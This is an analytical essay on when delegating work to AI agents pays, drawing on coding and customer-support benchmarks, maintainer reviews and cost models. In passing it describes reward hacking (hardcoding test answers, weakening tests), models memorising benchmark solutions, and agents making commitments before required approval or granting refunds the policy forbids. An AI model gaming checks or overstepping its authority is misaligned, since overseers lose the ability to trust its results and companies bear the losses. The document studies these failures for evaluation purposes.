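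A retry may not be a fresh attempt either. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a detector flagged 540 of a model's answers, of which 473 were wrong. Retrying fixed 58 of the wrong answers but spoiled 50 of the 67 right ones, for a net gain of eight. The model was only about 28% accurate, so stronger ones may do much better. But if retries never worked, the 20-step agent's success rate would return to 67%. The check would still be useful because it would stop nine in ten failing runs at their first error, and a person could take over.

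Repeated attempts can work very well when the steps are suitable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that completed a puzzle of over a million moves without a mistake, using a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and a vote among several attempts at each move. A few moves needed many more votes than the rest, which suggests that errors were correlated even in this task. The puzzle breaks down into tiny moves that follow a known rule, so it is much more like a workflow than the open-ended jobs for which Schluntz and Zhang recommend agents.

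### When delegation pays

Checks also cost money. Let *H* be the cost of having a person do a task, *c* the cost of running the agent, and *k* the cost of reviewing its result. The agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the checks catch a share *d* of its failures. When they catch one, a person redoes the task at cost *H*. When they miss one, the undetected failure causes a loss *L*. Delegation pays if

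$$c + k + (1-p)[dH + (1-d)L] < H.$$

Most of the advice on choosing tasks fits into this formula. Clear success criteria and feedback raise *p* and *d*. Human review raises *d* but adds *k*, and reversible actions lower *L*. The formula has no separate variable for conversation and action, the first condition in the 2024 post, but an agent that can ask for missing information should have a higher *p*.

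In an invented example, a developer would cost 200 for a coding task, while an agent costs 5 and reviewing its work costs 40. The agent succeeds 70% of the time, the checks catch 90% of failures, and an undetected failure costs 1,000. The expected cost of delegating is 5 + 40 + 0.3 × (0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 1,000), or 129, so the company saves 71.

With no checks, the same agent would cost 305, much more than the developer. If the company instead relied on free automatic tests that caught 60% of failures, the cost would be 161, so delegation would save money, but less than with review. A 60% catch rate is plausible. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026), tests caught 39 of the 64 wrong programs that one small model wrote and 56 of the 67 that another wrote. The value of *d* evidently depends on the agent's mistakes as well as on the tests.

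A better model can partly replace a check. If the agent succeeded more than about 80% of the time, delegation would be worthwhile even without checks. Above about 83%, reviewing every change would cost more than it saved, and the company would do better with the tests alone. These thresholds hold only while *L* stays at 1,000. *L* may rise if the company gives a better model larger jobs, where an undetected failure costs more. *L* is also an average, and rare disasters can account for most of it. If one undetected failure in a thousand costs a million, that adds 1,000 to *L*.

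Support cases are cheaper, which leaves less money for review. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a person would cost 6 per case, while the agent costs 0.5 and succeeds 80% of the time. Without review, half of the agent's failures are discovered, perhaps because customers complain. Review costs 3 and raises that share to 90%.

| Loss from an undetected failure | Agent without review | Agent with review | Person |
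|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | **4.10** | 5.18 | 6 |
| 60 | 7.10 | **5.78** | 6 |
| 80 | 9.10 | 6.18 | **6** |

Up to a loss of 43.5, the company's cheapest option is to let the agent work without review. From 43.5 to 71, it is cheapest to pay for review, and above 71, to leave the case to a person. Even where review is the best choice, it saves little. At a loss of 60, the reviewed agent is only 0.22 cheaper than the person, so a slightly slower reviewer would eliminate that saving.

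Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show that sharp switches of this kind are common to delegation when checking takes effort. In their model, a worker decides how much to delegate to AI and how carefully to check it. The worker's benefit changes at a constant rate as the share delegated grows, so it is generally best to delegate everything or nothing. A tiny difference in a worker's ability to spot errors can move them from one arrangement to another.

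Huang and colleagues also allow the worker and the employer to place different values on a failure. A worker who bears little of the loss may rationally check too little, without being lazy or overconfident. The same could apply to a company and its customers. If a support agent wrongly refuses a refund of 50 and the customer gives up, the customer loses 50, but the company may see no loss. The company's *L* is then too low, and the formula will give less review than customers would want.

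*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the pressure to skip review will grow, because computing makes automation cheaper while expert attention remains scarce. In the formula, *c* falls towards zero and *k* rises, which would favour more delegation and less review. That is sensible only if *p* improves fast enough to make up for the missing checks.

### When checking is as hard as doing

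Review is worthwhile only if it costs less than doing the work. Even if an agent never failed, *k* would have to be lower than *H* − *c*. Wei gives several examples where checking saves little or no time. Verifying the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

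Customer support may be closer to these examples than it looks. To check whether an agent was right to refuse a refund, a reviewer has to read the conversation, look up the order and consult the shop's rules. That is most of the original job, so review may cost more than half as much as having a person do the work.

Software presents a different difficulty, because a layperson can see that a social network loads its pages but not that it keeps passwords safe. A security flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, but confirming that none remain means considering every input an attacker might try. Tests cover only a sample of those inputs, so a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that wasn't tested.

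An agent can sometimes make its work easier to check by supplying evidence. A computer can quickly multiply two very large prime numbers, but someone who sees only the product may be unable to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the computer also supplies the primes, the check is easy. Similarly, a support agent could attach the order record and the rule behind its decision. This saves the reviewer time, but it doesn't help if the agent overlooked a rule it should have applied.

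### What the criterion leaves out

A clear success criterion can still cover only part of what people want. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it their target. For example, the share of support cases that an agent resolves may track good service until the company tries to raise it, which it can do by making the button for reaching a human harder to find.

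An agent can also pass a check with wrong work without any intent to game it, simply by trying until something passes. Suppose each attempt at a hard coding task has a 5% chance of being right, and the tests accept every correct program and one in ten wrong ones. A single attempt then has a 9.5% chance of producing a wrong program that passes. If the agent tries up to 20 times and submits the first program that passes, it submits a correct program 33% of the time and a wrong one 63% of the time.

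This calculation uses the model in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which treats attempts at the same task as independent. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same pattern in real coding tests. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and false passes became more likely on the hard ones that remained. In this calculation, the feedback loop that raised the 20-step agent from 67% to 95% mostly produces undetected failures because the agent is much worse at the task, even though the check still catches 90% of errors. An agent that deliberately gamed the tests would produce even more undetected failures.

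Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the human version in 1991. In their model, a worker divides effort between several parts of a job, only some of which the employer can measure. If working on one part makes it harder to work on another, a bonus for the measured part draws effort away from the rest. When the unmeasured part matters enough, the employer can do better by paying a fixed wage, provided the worker will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Their best-known example is teaching, where rewarding test scores could lead teachers to neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

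The argument applies only partly to AI agents. An agent doesn't work for a bonus, but it has a limited number of steps, and its training may have rewarded the results that developers could score. An employer can drop the bonus and trust a teacher's professional standards, but a developer who removes the tests leaves a coding agent with less feedback and no more reason to write maintainable code. It seems better to keep the tests and have people review what the tests don't cover, as Schluntz and Zhang advise for code, though this is harder to arrange in customer support.

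## Controlled tests in software: what passing the tests shows

Tests don't check all of a programmer's work, and researchers have tried to measure how much they miss. Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 tasks on which Anthropic's agent scored 49% in 2024. Each task starts from a problem that someone reported to one of 12 open-source Python projects and a developer later fixed. The agent receives the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix.

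Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe the two sets of tests that grade an agent's fix. The first set fails on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second set passes on the original code and must still pass afterward, which guards against a fix that breaks something else. The agent solves the task only if every test in both sets passes. It doesn't see the tests written for the fix, though it can write and run its own tests.

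Most of the tasks are small. The engineers who vetted them estimated that an experienced developer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them, 15 minutes to an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three tasks.

The benchmark also contains only problems with unusually clear success criteria. OpenAI created it in 2024 from an older and larger collection. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks for vague descriptions and for tests that would reject a correct fix. OpenAI excluded more than two-thirds of the tasks. All 1,699 came from popular projects with test suites, so clear criteria seem to be rarer in software than the field's reputation for them suggests, at least when the agent cannot ask anyone what a task description means.

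### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four project maintainers reviewed AI-written pull requests that the tests had already graded. The maintainers came from three of the 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests covering 95 of the tasks. Five models had written the code, the oldest a Claude 3.5 Sonnet from mid-2024 and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025.

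The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, without being told who had written each change. They accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had merged all 47 at the time. Much of the disagreement seems to have been over finishing touches, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human fixes as at least 80% ready. METR treated 68% as the practical maximum and divided the AI merge rates by it, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time got an adjusted score of 50%.

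After this adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests.

Across the five models, about 56% of attempts passed the tests, and maintainers accepted about 21% of all attempts. They therefore rejected more than 60% of the changes that had passed. The adjustment divides the acceptance rate by 68%, which lowers the rejected share to about 45%.

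The estimate of the gap rests on only 47 human changes. If the true acceptance rate for such changes were 55%, which a sample of that size doesn't rule out, the gap would be about 18 points, and at 80% it would be about 30. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, but it was substantial in all three, and only a very unlucky sample could account for it.

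The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. The mildest was poor code quality, such as long-winded code or disregard for the project's conventions. A more serious reason was that the change broke other parts of the program. The most serious was that the change did not correctly fix the reported problem, even though it had passed the tests.

A complaint about style only confirms that the tests cover part of what people want, since people don't write these tests to measure whether code is tidy. It is a more serious problem for tests as a clear success criterion when a change passes and the bug is still there, because the tests were written to detect that bug.

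The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more cases where its passing changes didn't work. Claude Opus 4 had a similar merge rate to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its unsuccessful changes passed the tests and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5, OpenAI's model in the study, was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

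Some of METR's arrangements favoured the agents. It removed stray debugging files from their work and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, though projects normally want tests with a fix. Other arrangements put the agents at a disadvantage. The maintainers could not run the usual automatic checks, and each agent had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor whose change needs work gets comments and tries again. For this reason METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects better instructions would solve many of the problems.

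That reply is persuasive, particularly for code quality, because a comment such as "use the function we already have for this" is easy to follow. If one round of comments made half of the rejected changes acceptable, maintainers would merge about 69% of passing changes instead of about 38%, before any adjustment. That is roughly the same as the 68% they accepted from humans. The study can therefore be read as measuring what agents lose when they have tests but no feedback from the people who will own the code.

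The results don't show whether better models close the gap between test scores and merge rates, and the newest model in the study is more than a year old. Test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than merge rates over the period, which might suggest a widening gap, but the difference was only about four points a year, with a standard error of 12, among models that led the field on release. Newer models score higher on the tests, but by early 2026 the tests had become hard to trust.

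### When the tests are wrong

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was that the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests load a function called "get_annotation". That name doesn't appear in the report, and a programmer can solve the problem without it. An agent that chooses any other name fails before the tests check its work.

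In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description had left out. One developer had fixed three problems in a function for modular arithmetic, and the tests checked all three fixes. The task described only one of the problems, so models often failed despite fixing that problem correctly.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit. Brand and Denain had estimated 5% to 10% the year before, after examining 40 tasks that the leading systems could not solve. By OpenAI's count, a model that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score at most 84%, so a leading score of 80.9% left very little room to measure further improvement.

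Some models nevertheless passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the tests required a new setting in the web framework Django, "edit_only", that the task description did not mention. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from Django's release notes. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some of the original fixes from memory. All three had evidently been trained on at least some of the answers.

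OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. AI agents working with a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, while human engineers reviewing the same suspicious cases found 249.

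If only 70% of the tasks are sound, the leading model, which scored 80.3%, must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. It may have memorised some solutions, since OpenAI found some contamination in this benchmark too, though less than in the earlier one. It may also have guessed unstated requirements correctly from the surrounding code. Some broken tasks have tests that check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

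METR's study found that tests accept too many fixes, whereas most of the faults OpenAI found in its two audits make tests reject good ones. METR also looked for wrongly rejected fixes and found them in only one of the 27 tasks it checked, though it did not choose those tasks at random. The difference may also come from what each group counted as good, since a fix with an unexpected function name can work perfectly even though a maintainer would send it back.

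An over-strict test does much less harm in ordinary work than in a benchmark. A coding agent that can see the pylint test and its error message notices the missing name and adds the function. The same agent fails the benchmark task because it can't see the test and gets no second try.

OpenAI blames many of the faults on where the tasks come from. Developers wrote the original reports and tests for each other, often during long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, and the benchmarks leave out those exchanges. This gives some support to the first of the four conditions, that a task should require both conversation and action. Schluntz and Zhang didn't explain why conversation should matter for coding. The audits suggest that it matters because a bug report often doesn't contain the whole success criterion, and somebody has to ask for the rest.

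### Feedback and its price

The same model can score very differently depending on the software around it, usually called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model tools and returns their results. Some scaffolds catch errors when the code runs, or flag faulty code as the model edits it. Others have the model write several solutions and pick one.

| Model | Scaffold | Score | Other scaffold | Score |
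|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Standard | 62.3% | Custom | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o | SWE-Agent | 23% | Agentless | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Brand and Denain's tools | 33% | Agentless | 57.6% |

These comparisons, which Brand and Denain collected, show how much the scaffold can matter, but they don't isolate the effect of feedback because scaffolds differ in several ways at once, including their instructions and tools.

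The second and third rows also suggest that coding does not always need an agent. SWE-Agent lets the model choose its own steps, while Agentless takes the model through fixed stages, which makes it a workflow in the sense of the 2024 post. Both models did better in the workflow. This may be partly because some models of that period often failed to use the tools in Brand and Denain's setup, and a failed tool call could end the attempt. A model that cannot use its tools gains little from a feedback loop. The results are from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since trained models heavily for this kind of work, so the advantage of Agentless may well have disappeared.

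Feedback from tests also has a drawback, because an agent that can see the tests can try to pass them without solving the problem. It might write code that returns the expected answers only for the inputs in the tests, or weaken a test it cannot pass. Researchers call this reward hacking. The benchmark's hidden tests make it much harder, since an agent cannot tailor its code to a test it hasn't seen, unless it memorized that test in training.

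METR has had the same problem with its own tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update to the set of 170 tasks that METR uses to measure progress, removed 15 tasks and rewrote the definitions of 40 others. These tasks generally had confusing descriptions, scoring mistakes, or a score that a model could easily earn without doing the work. Although people who measure AI professionally had designed the tasks, nearly a third had to be removed or revised, about the same share as in SWE-Bench Pro.

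A development team could follow the benchmark's example and withhold some tests from the agent until a final check. The agent would have less feedback for correcting its work, but passing the withheld tests would prove more than passing tests it had already used. This seems worthwhile where an undetected failure would be serious, but it is probably more trouble than it saves for a small repair that a maintainer will read anyway.

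### Beyond automatic checks

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

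All of this concerns work that suits automatic checks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an earlier set of tasks as self-contained and well specified, with clear success criteria. In effect, the time horizon measures how agents perform when the second condition of the 2024 post is met almost perfectly.

The maintainer study gives a rough idea of how much that matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes on SWE-bench Verified when judged by the tests, but only about eight minutes when judged by the maintainers. METR describes the test-based figure as roughly a sevenfold overstatement. The same ratio would reduce a horizon of 27 hours to about four. There is no strong reason to expect the ratio to stay the same, and METR warns that such estimates are unstable because the benchmark has so few long tasks. But four hours would still be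 far more than any model managed on the automatic measure in early 2025.

Kinniment and colleagues also included work that no program can grade. In one task, models had to design tests of AI that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff judged the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

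The models are improving at this work too. The staff rated the designs of Opus 5.5, a much later successor to Claude Opus 4, "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, they had rated all the models' designs "clearly below the bar". It is unclear how fast the improvement will continue. Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the report has only a few tasks of this kind, and that most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

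Other evidence suggests that progress has been fastest where checking is easy. The research group Epoch AI found a recent acceleration in AI capabilities on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to verify. Verifier's law would predict this pattern, but developers have also concentrated on programming and mathematics, which alone might explain it.

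The writer and investor Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), and argues that mechanical scoring biases benchmarks towards tidy tasks. Naam compares benchmark results with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, using a stricter standard, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For real research tasks, Naam puts this length at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

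The direction of this result is believable, since OpenAI reports that its models do worse on the jobs its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. The size is less certain, because Naam inferred the longer estimates from a separate index of model ability, and some of the jobs inside the companies may have been impossible. Real jobs also differ from benchmark tasks in ways other than how easily someone can check them. They may depend on unwritten knowledge or on a colleague who has not replied yet, and an agent could fail for either reason even if there were a perfect test to check its work.

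### Freelance work with human judges

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) comes closer to testing whether agents need automatic checks, because it doesn't use any. It consists of 240 real freelance projects from many fields, worth $144,000 in total. A paid professional has already completed each one. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's, as The Decoder describes, and the score is the share of projects in which they rate the agent's work at least as good.

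The scores after the launch come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and, for November 2026, from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Agent's model | Published | Work at least as good as the professional's |
|---|---|---:|
| Best agent at launch | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | First half of 2026 | 4.2% |
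| GPT-5.5 | Mid-2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | About 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

In 13 months, the best result rose from six projects to about 99. Agents still do best on work that can be checked automatically, but they can now also do useful work without a test suite to guide them. In late 2025, it was reasonable to conclude from the index that they were nearly useless without one.

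The index does not show that clear success criteria are unnecessary, because every project has a brief and produces work that a judge can compare with a professional's version. That is a fairly clear criterion, even though no program can apply it. METR's staff had no professional version for comparison when they judged new designs for tests. The freelance projects and METR's judgement tasks differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison, but the results fit the idea that agents benefit from a recognisable goal, whether or not software can check it.

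A client who gives such a project to an agent still doesn't know whether the result will be among the 41%. In a coding task, a failed test may give a warning, but here somebody has to inspect the result. The average project is worth $600. If the client always recognises bad work and pays a professional the full price to redo it, then by the delegation formula, delegation saves money as long as the agent and the inspection together cost less than 41.3% of $600, or about $248. In October 2025 the limit would have been $15. The true limit is probably somewhat lower than $248, since the projects that agents complete may be the cheaper ones, and it falls further if the client sometimes accepts work that a professional would have recognised as bad.

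## Controlled tests in customer support: simulated customers and company rules

Support departments have no test suites, so researchers invented other automatic ways to grade support agents. The best known is τ-bench, the source of Mei Davis's return and the botched keyboard exchange. Yao and colleagues built it in 2024 at Sierra, a company that sells AI customer service agents. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. The agent has a written company policy and tools that read or change a database. After the conversation, a program checks whether the database matches what the correct actions would have produced. Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer certain facts, such as how much Mei Davis would save with each option.

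The comparison works only if each task has one correct ending. Mei Davis's instructions state which option she prefers, because otherwise the simulated customer might choose the return in one run and the exchange in the next. Yao and colleagues ran each of the 115 retail tasks more than 40 times and looked for ambiguous instructions in the ones that the agent rarely solved. Another 50 tasks take place at an airline with more complicated rules.

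### A polite refund that fails

The airline lets any customer cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business passengers can always cancel, but economy passengers need travel insurance and a reason the insurance covers, such as illness. The same rules apply whatever the customer's membership status.

Suppose a gold member booked an economy ticket five days ago without insurance and has since fallen ill. The agent responds sympathetically, finds the reservation, explains the details of the cancellation and gets an explicit yes before calling the cancellation tool. The tool accepts the request because it doesn't check whether the policy allows it. The agent then promises a refund within five to seven business days. It fails the task because the policy doesn't allow this cancellation, so the correct database still contains the booking.

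Nothing in the conversation reveals the mistake, whereas in the keyboard case the software returned an error. The customer would probably give the agent top marks, so the agent would meet Anthropic's suggested satisfaction target of 4 out of 5 while giving away the airline's money. Customer satisfaction and compliance with the airline's rules are both clear criteria, but here they lead to opposite judgments of the agent.

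The airline could prevent this by building the rule into the cancellation tool, as τ-bench does for some other rules. For example, the software rejects a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, so the agent gets immediate feedback and the mistake does no harm. But a programmer can only do this for rules that depend on facts in the database, and the database doesn't record whether a customer is really ill.

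Yao and colleagues also tested agents without giving them the company's rules. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 61% to 57% in the shop and from 33% to 11% at the airline. The drop was smaller in the shop apparently because most of its rules are common sense. A company with unusual rules can therefore expect more mistakes than the retail results suggest.

An agent can also pass while breaking the policy. If it processes a return without asking for confirmation, the database still ends up as it should. An agent can also fail by being more generous than the policy allows. The airline allows a $100 certificate per passenger when it cancels a flight, but only for certain customers who complain and ask for compensation, so an agent that offers the certificate unprompted fails. The score measures whether the agent did what the company wanted, which customers may not consider good service.

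### Succeeding every time

A developer can let a coding agent try several times and keep an attempt that passes the tests. A customer usually has one conversation, so Yao and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and the attempts are independent, its chance of eight successes in a row is $0.9^8$, or about 43%.

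To estimate pass^k, researchers run a task *n* times, count the successes *s*, and calculate the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

$$\frac{\binom{s}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For instance, if an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs, 28 of the 45 possible pairs of runs consist of two successes, so the estimated chance of succeeding twice in a row is 62%.

GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, solved 61% of retail tasks on average but fewer than 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have solved only about 2% all eight times. GPT-4o must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others only rarely.

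That difference matters to a company because predictable failures are much easier to manage. Suppose one agent fails a tenth of the time on every kind of request, while another always fails on one kind in ten and never on the rest. If all kinds are equally common, both fail one customer in ten. But pass^8, the chance of handling the same request correctly in all eight trials, is 43% for the first agent and 90% for the second. The company can send the requests the second agent can't handle to its staff. With the first agent, any request can go wrong, so a single successful trial before launch proves very little.

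### Customers who act, phone in or hold back

In technical support, the customer often has to do part of the work. *τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a phone company whose simulated customers each have a simulated phone. The agent can change the account, for example by enabling roaming, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode. A program then checks whether the phone works.

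Barres, Dong and colleagues ran the same tasks without a customer, giving the agent a written summary of the problem and control of the phone. The success rate was 18 percentage points higher for GPT-4.1 and 25 points higher for OpenAI's o4-mini. This is the closest thing to a controlled test of the 2024 post's first condition, that a task requires both conversation and action, and it suggests that conversation makes a task harder for an agent. The written summary also stated the success criteria, so the difference may not be due to conversation alone. Still, the first condition seems to describe work where simpler software struggles, and it is little help in identifying where agents are reliable.

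The penalty from conversation has since almost disappeared on this test. The best model named in the 2025 summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 49% of the phone company's tasks, while GPT-5.5 scored 98.0% in 2026, according to gentic.news. Conversation can therefore lower GPT-5.5's score by at most two points. But the simulated customers are unusually cooperative, since they are designed to react to the agent's requests and have no plans of their own.

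Agents still do worse by phone than by text. Sierra's *τ-voice* tests them on 278 of the same support tasks, using simulated phone calls with accents, street noise and poor connections. The best voice agent's score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, while the best text agents scored about 85%. *τ³-Bench*, Sierra's announcement of the wider test, reports that failure to identify the caller is the most important cause of failed tasks. If the agent mishears one letter of a name or email address, it cannot find the account, and the rest of the task fails. Noise can also drown out a customer's "yes", which weakens customer confirmation, the only form of human oversight in support before an action takes effect.

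Some tests include customers who hold back information. One τ-bench traveller doesn't volunteer anything, and in *MM-tau-p²* (2026) customers may leave out details, correct the agent or add new requirements halfway through. Outright false statements get less attention. A banking task from Sierra comes close to testing these, since the agent has to refuse a customer's claim that contradicts the bank's policy.

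The simulated customers also make mistakes. People reviewing transcripts for τ²-bench found them in 40% of retail, 47% of airline and 16% of phone company conversations. The mistakes made the task impossible in 12%, 13% and 6% of conversations, respectively. Some of the early failures were therefore not the agents' fault, like those OpenAI traced to faulty tests in coding benchmarks. Sierra has since corrected many of the older tasks, partly in response to an audit by Amazon.

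### Do the tests still separate models?

The older tasks no longer distinguish well between the best models. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that leading models routinely score above 80% on all three older sets, and introduces a harder one. The agent no longer receives the whole policy at the start, but has to search a bank's 698 documents, and an average task requires information from about 19 of them. In one task, a customer disputes a transaction and asks for a higher credit limit. The agent has to find the policy for each request and realise that the order in which it handles the requests matters.

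| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | 61% (GPT-4o, 2024) | Above 80% (leading models, 2026) |
| Airline | 35% (GPT-4o, 2024) | Above 80% (leading models, 2026) |
| Phone company | 49% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025) | 98% (GPT-5.5, 2026) |
| Bank | 25.5% (GPT-5.2, March 2026) | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max, latest) |
| Support by phone | 30% (OpenAI's voice model, August 2025) | 67% (xAI's voice model, April 2026) |

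The latest banking score, 51%, comes from the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models. The next two models scored 50.7% and 50.5%, so the test hardly distinguishes the top three, though it does separate strong models from weak ones. The top three don't include newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, possibly because nobody has tested them, so the 51% may be out of date.

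In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the phone company test in its main index with the banking test, because harder tasks separate the leading models better. It later replaced the banking test with a business automation test whose tasks are private. The current index, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, includes no tests from the τ-bench family.

Most of a real bank's customers ask easier questions than those in the test, so a score of 51% does not mean that agents would fail half of them. The test is more useful for showing what goes wrong. When Sierra gave models the relevant documents, the best score was still about 40%. In early 2026, then, agents had trouble both finding the rules and working out what the rules required.

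Consistency improved faster than the average score. GPT-5.2 solved 25.5% of the banking tasks on a single attempt and 9.3% on all four attempts, while GPT-5.5 solved 37.4% and 20.6%. By these figures, when GPT-5.2 solved a task once, it had about a 36% chance of solving it the next three times as well, compared with about 55% for GPT-5.5.

### Business software and unhelpful feedback

*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 150 tasks in the systems of a simulated retailer of computer parts. Experts with customer support experience wrote the tasks. In December 2025 the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of them. A language model graded the results against detailed guidelines written by people, so the criteria could cover answers as well as changes to a database.

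In one task, GPT-5 had to identify which support tickets belonged under "returns". One was from a parent requesting a refund because a child had used their card without permission. The parent mentioned that the package had arrived a few hours earlier, so the refund would require a return. GPT-5 read the ticket but did not make this connection and left the ticket off its list. The omission would not have caused a software error.

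In another task, a customer asked about graphics cards from Vortex Labs. The database spelled the name without a space, so the search found nothing. Three models told the customer that the shop didn't stock the cards. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, treated the empty result as a sign of a possible mistake and searched by product name instead. As feedback, an empty search result is much easier to misread than a failing software test.

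### Knowing when to hand over

τ-bench's rules forbid an escalation unless the request is beyond what the agent can do. The scoring can miss violations of this rule, because a transfer does not change the database. In the airline case, an agent that correctly refused the refund, one that needlessly transferred the customer, and one that never understood the request would all leave the booking in place. All three would pass, unless the task also required particular information in the reply.

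τ²-bench includes some tasks that only a transfer can resolve. In the banking test, Sierra noticed that when customers became increasingly frustrated, GPT-5.5 searched for the right escalation procedure, while weaker models stuck to their original plan. That is encouraging, but Sierra does not report how often agents escalated when they should have, or how often they did so unnecessarily.

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on a related skill, knowing what an agent may decide, promise or reveal and when it needs someone's approval. It gave agents 100 simulated workdays in 60 occupations, including customer service, with language models playing the colleagues. The tasks are technically easy, and the difficulty lies in judging these limits.

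In one task, the agent spends a workday as a television programming director, and a network broadcast displaces an advertiser's show. The agent may not offer the advertiser another slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model tested, attempted the task three times. It got everything right once and made the offer too early twice. In one of those two attempts, it tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already read it.

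Across all tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 68.2% of the time on a single run. Among tasks with three graded runs, it solved 84.0% at least once and 50.0% every time. The average model passed 92.8% of the checks on technical work but only 74.9% of those on respecting other people's authority. The three strongest configurations passed 86.0% of the authority checks. Anthropic's target for recognising when to escalate is 95%. That target measures something different, since asking a manager for approval is only one form of escalation, but the gap is still a reason for caution.

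These scores probably understate how well agents do on ordinary workdays, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed. Professionals who took the agent's place did no better than the average agent on discretion, but they were new to the company and the clock ran at eight times normal speed.

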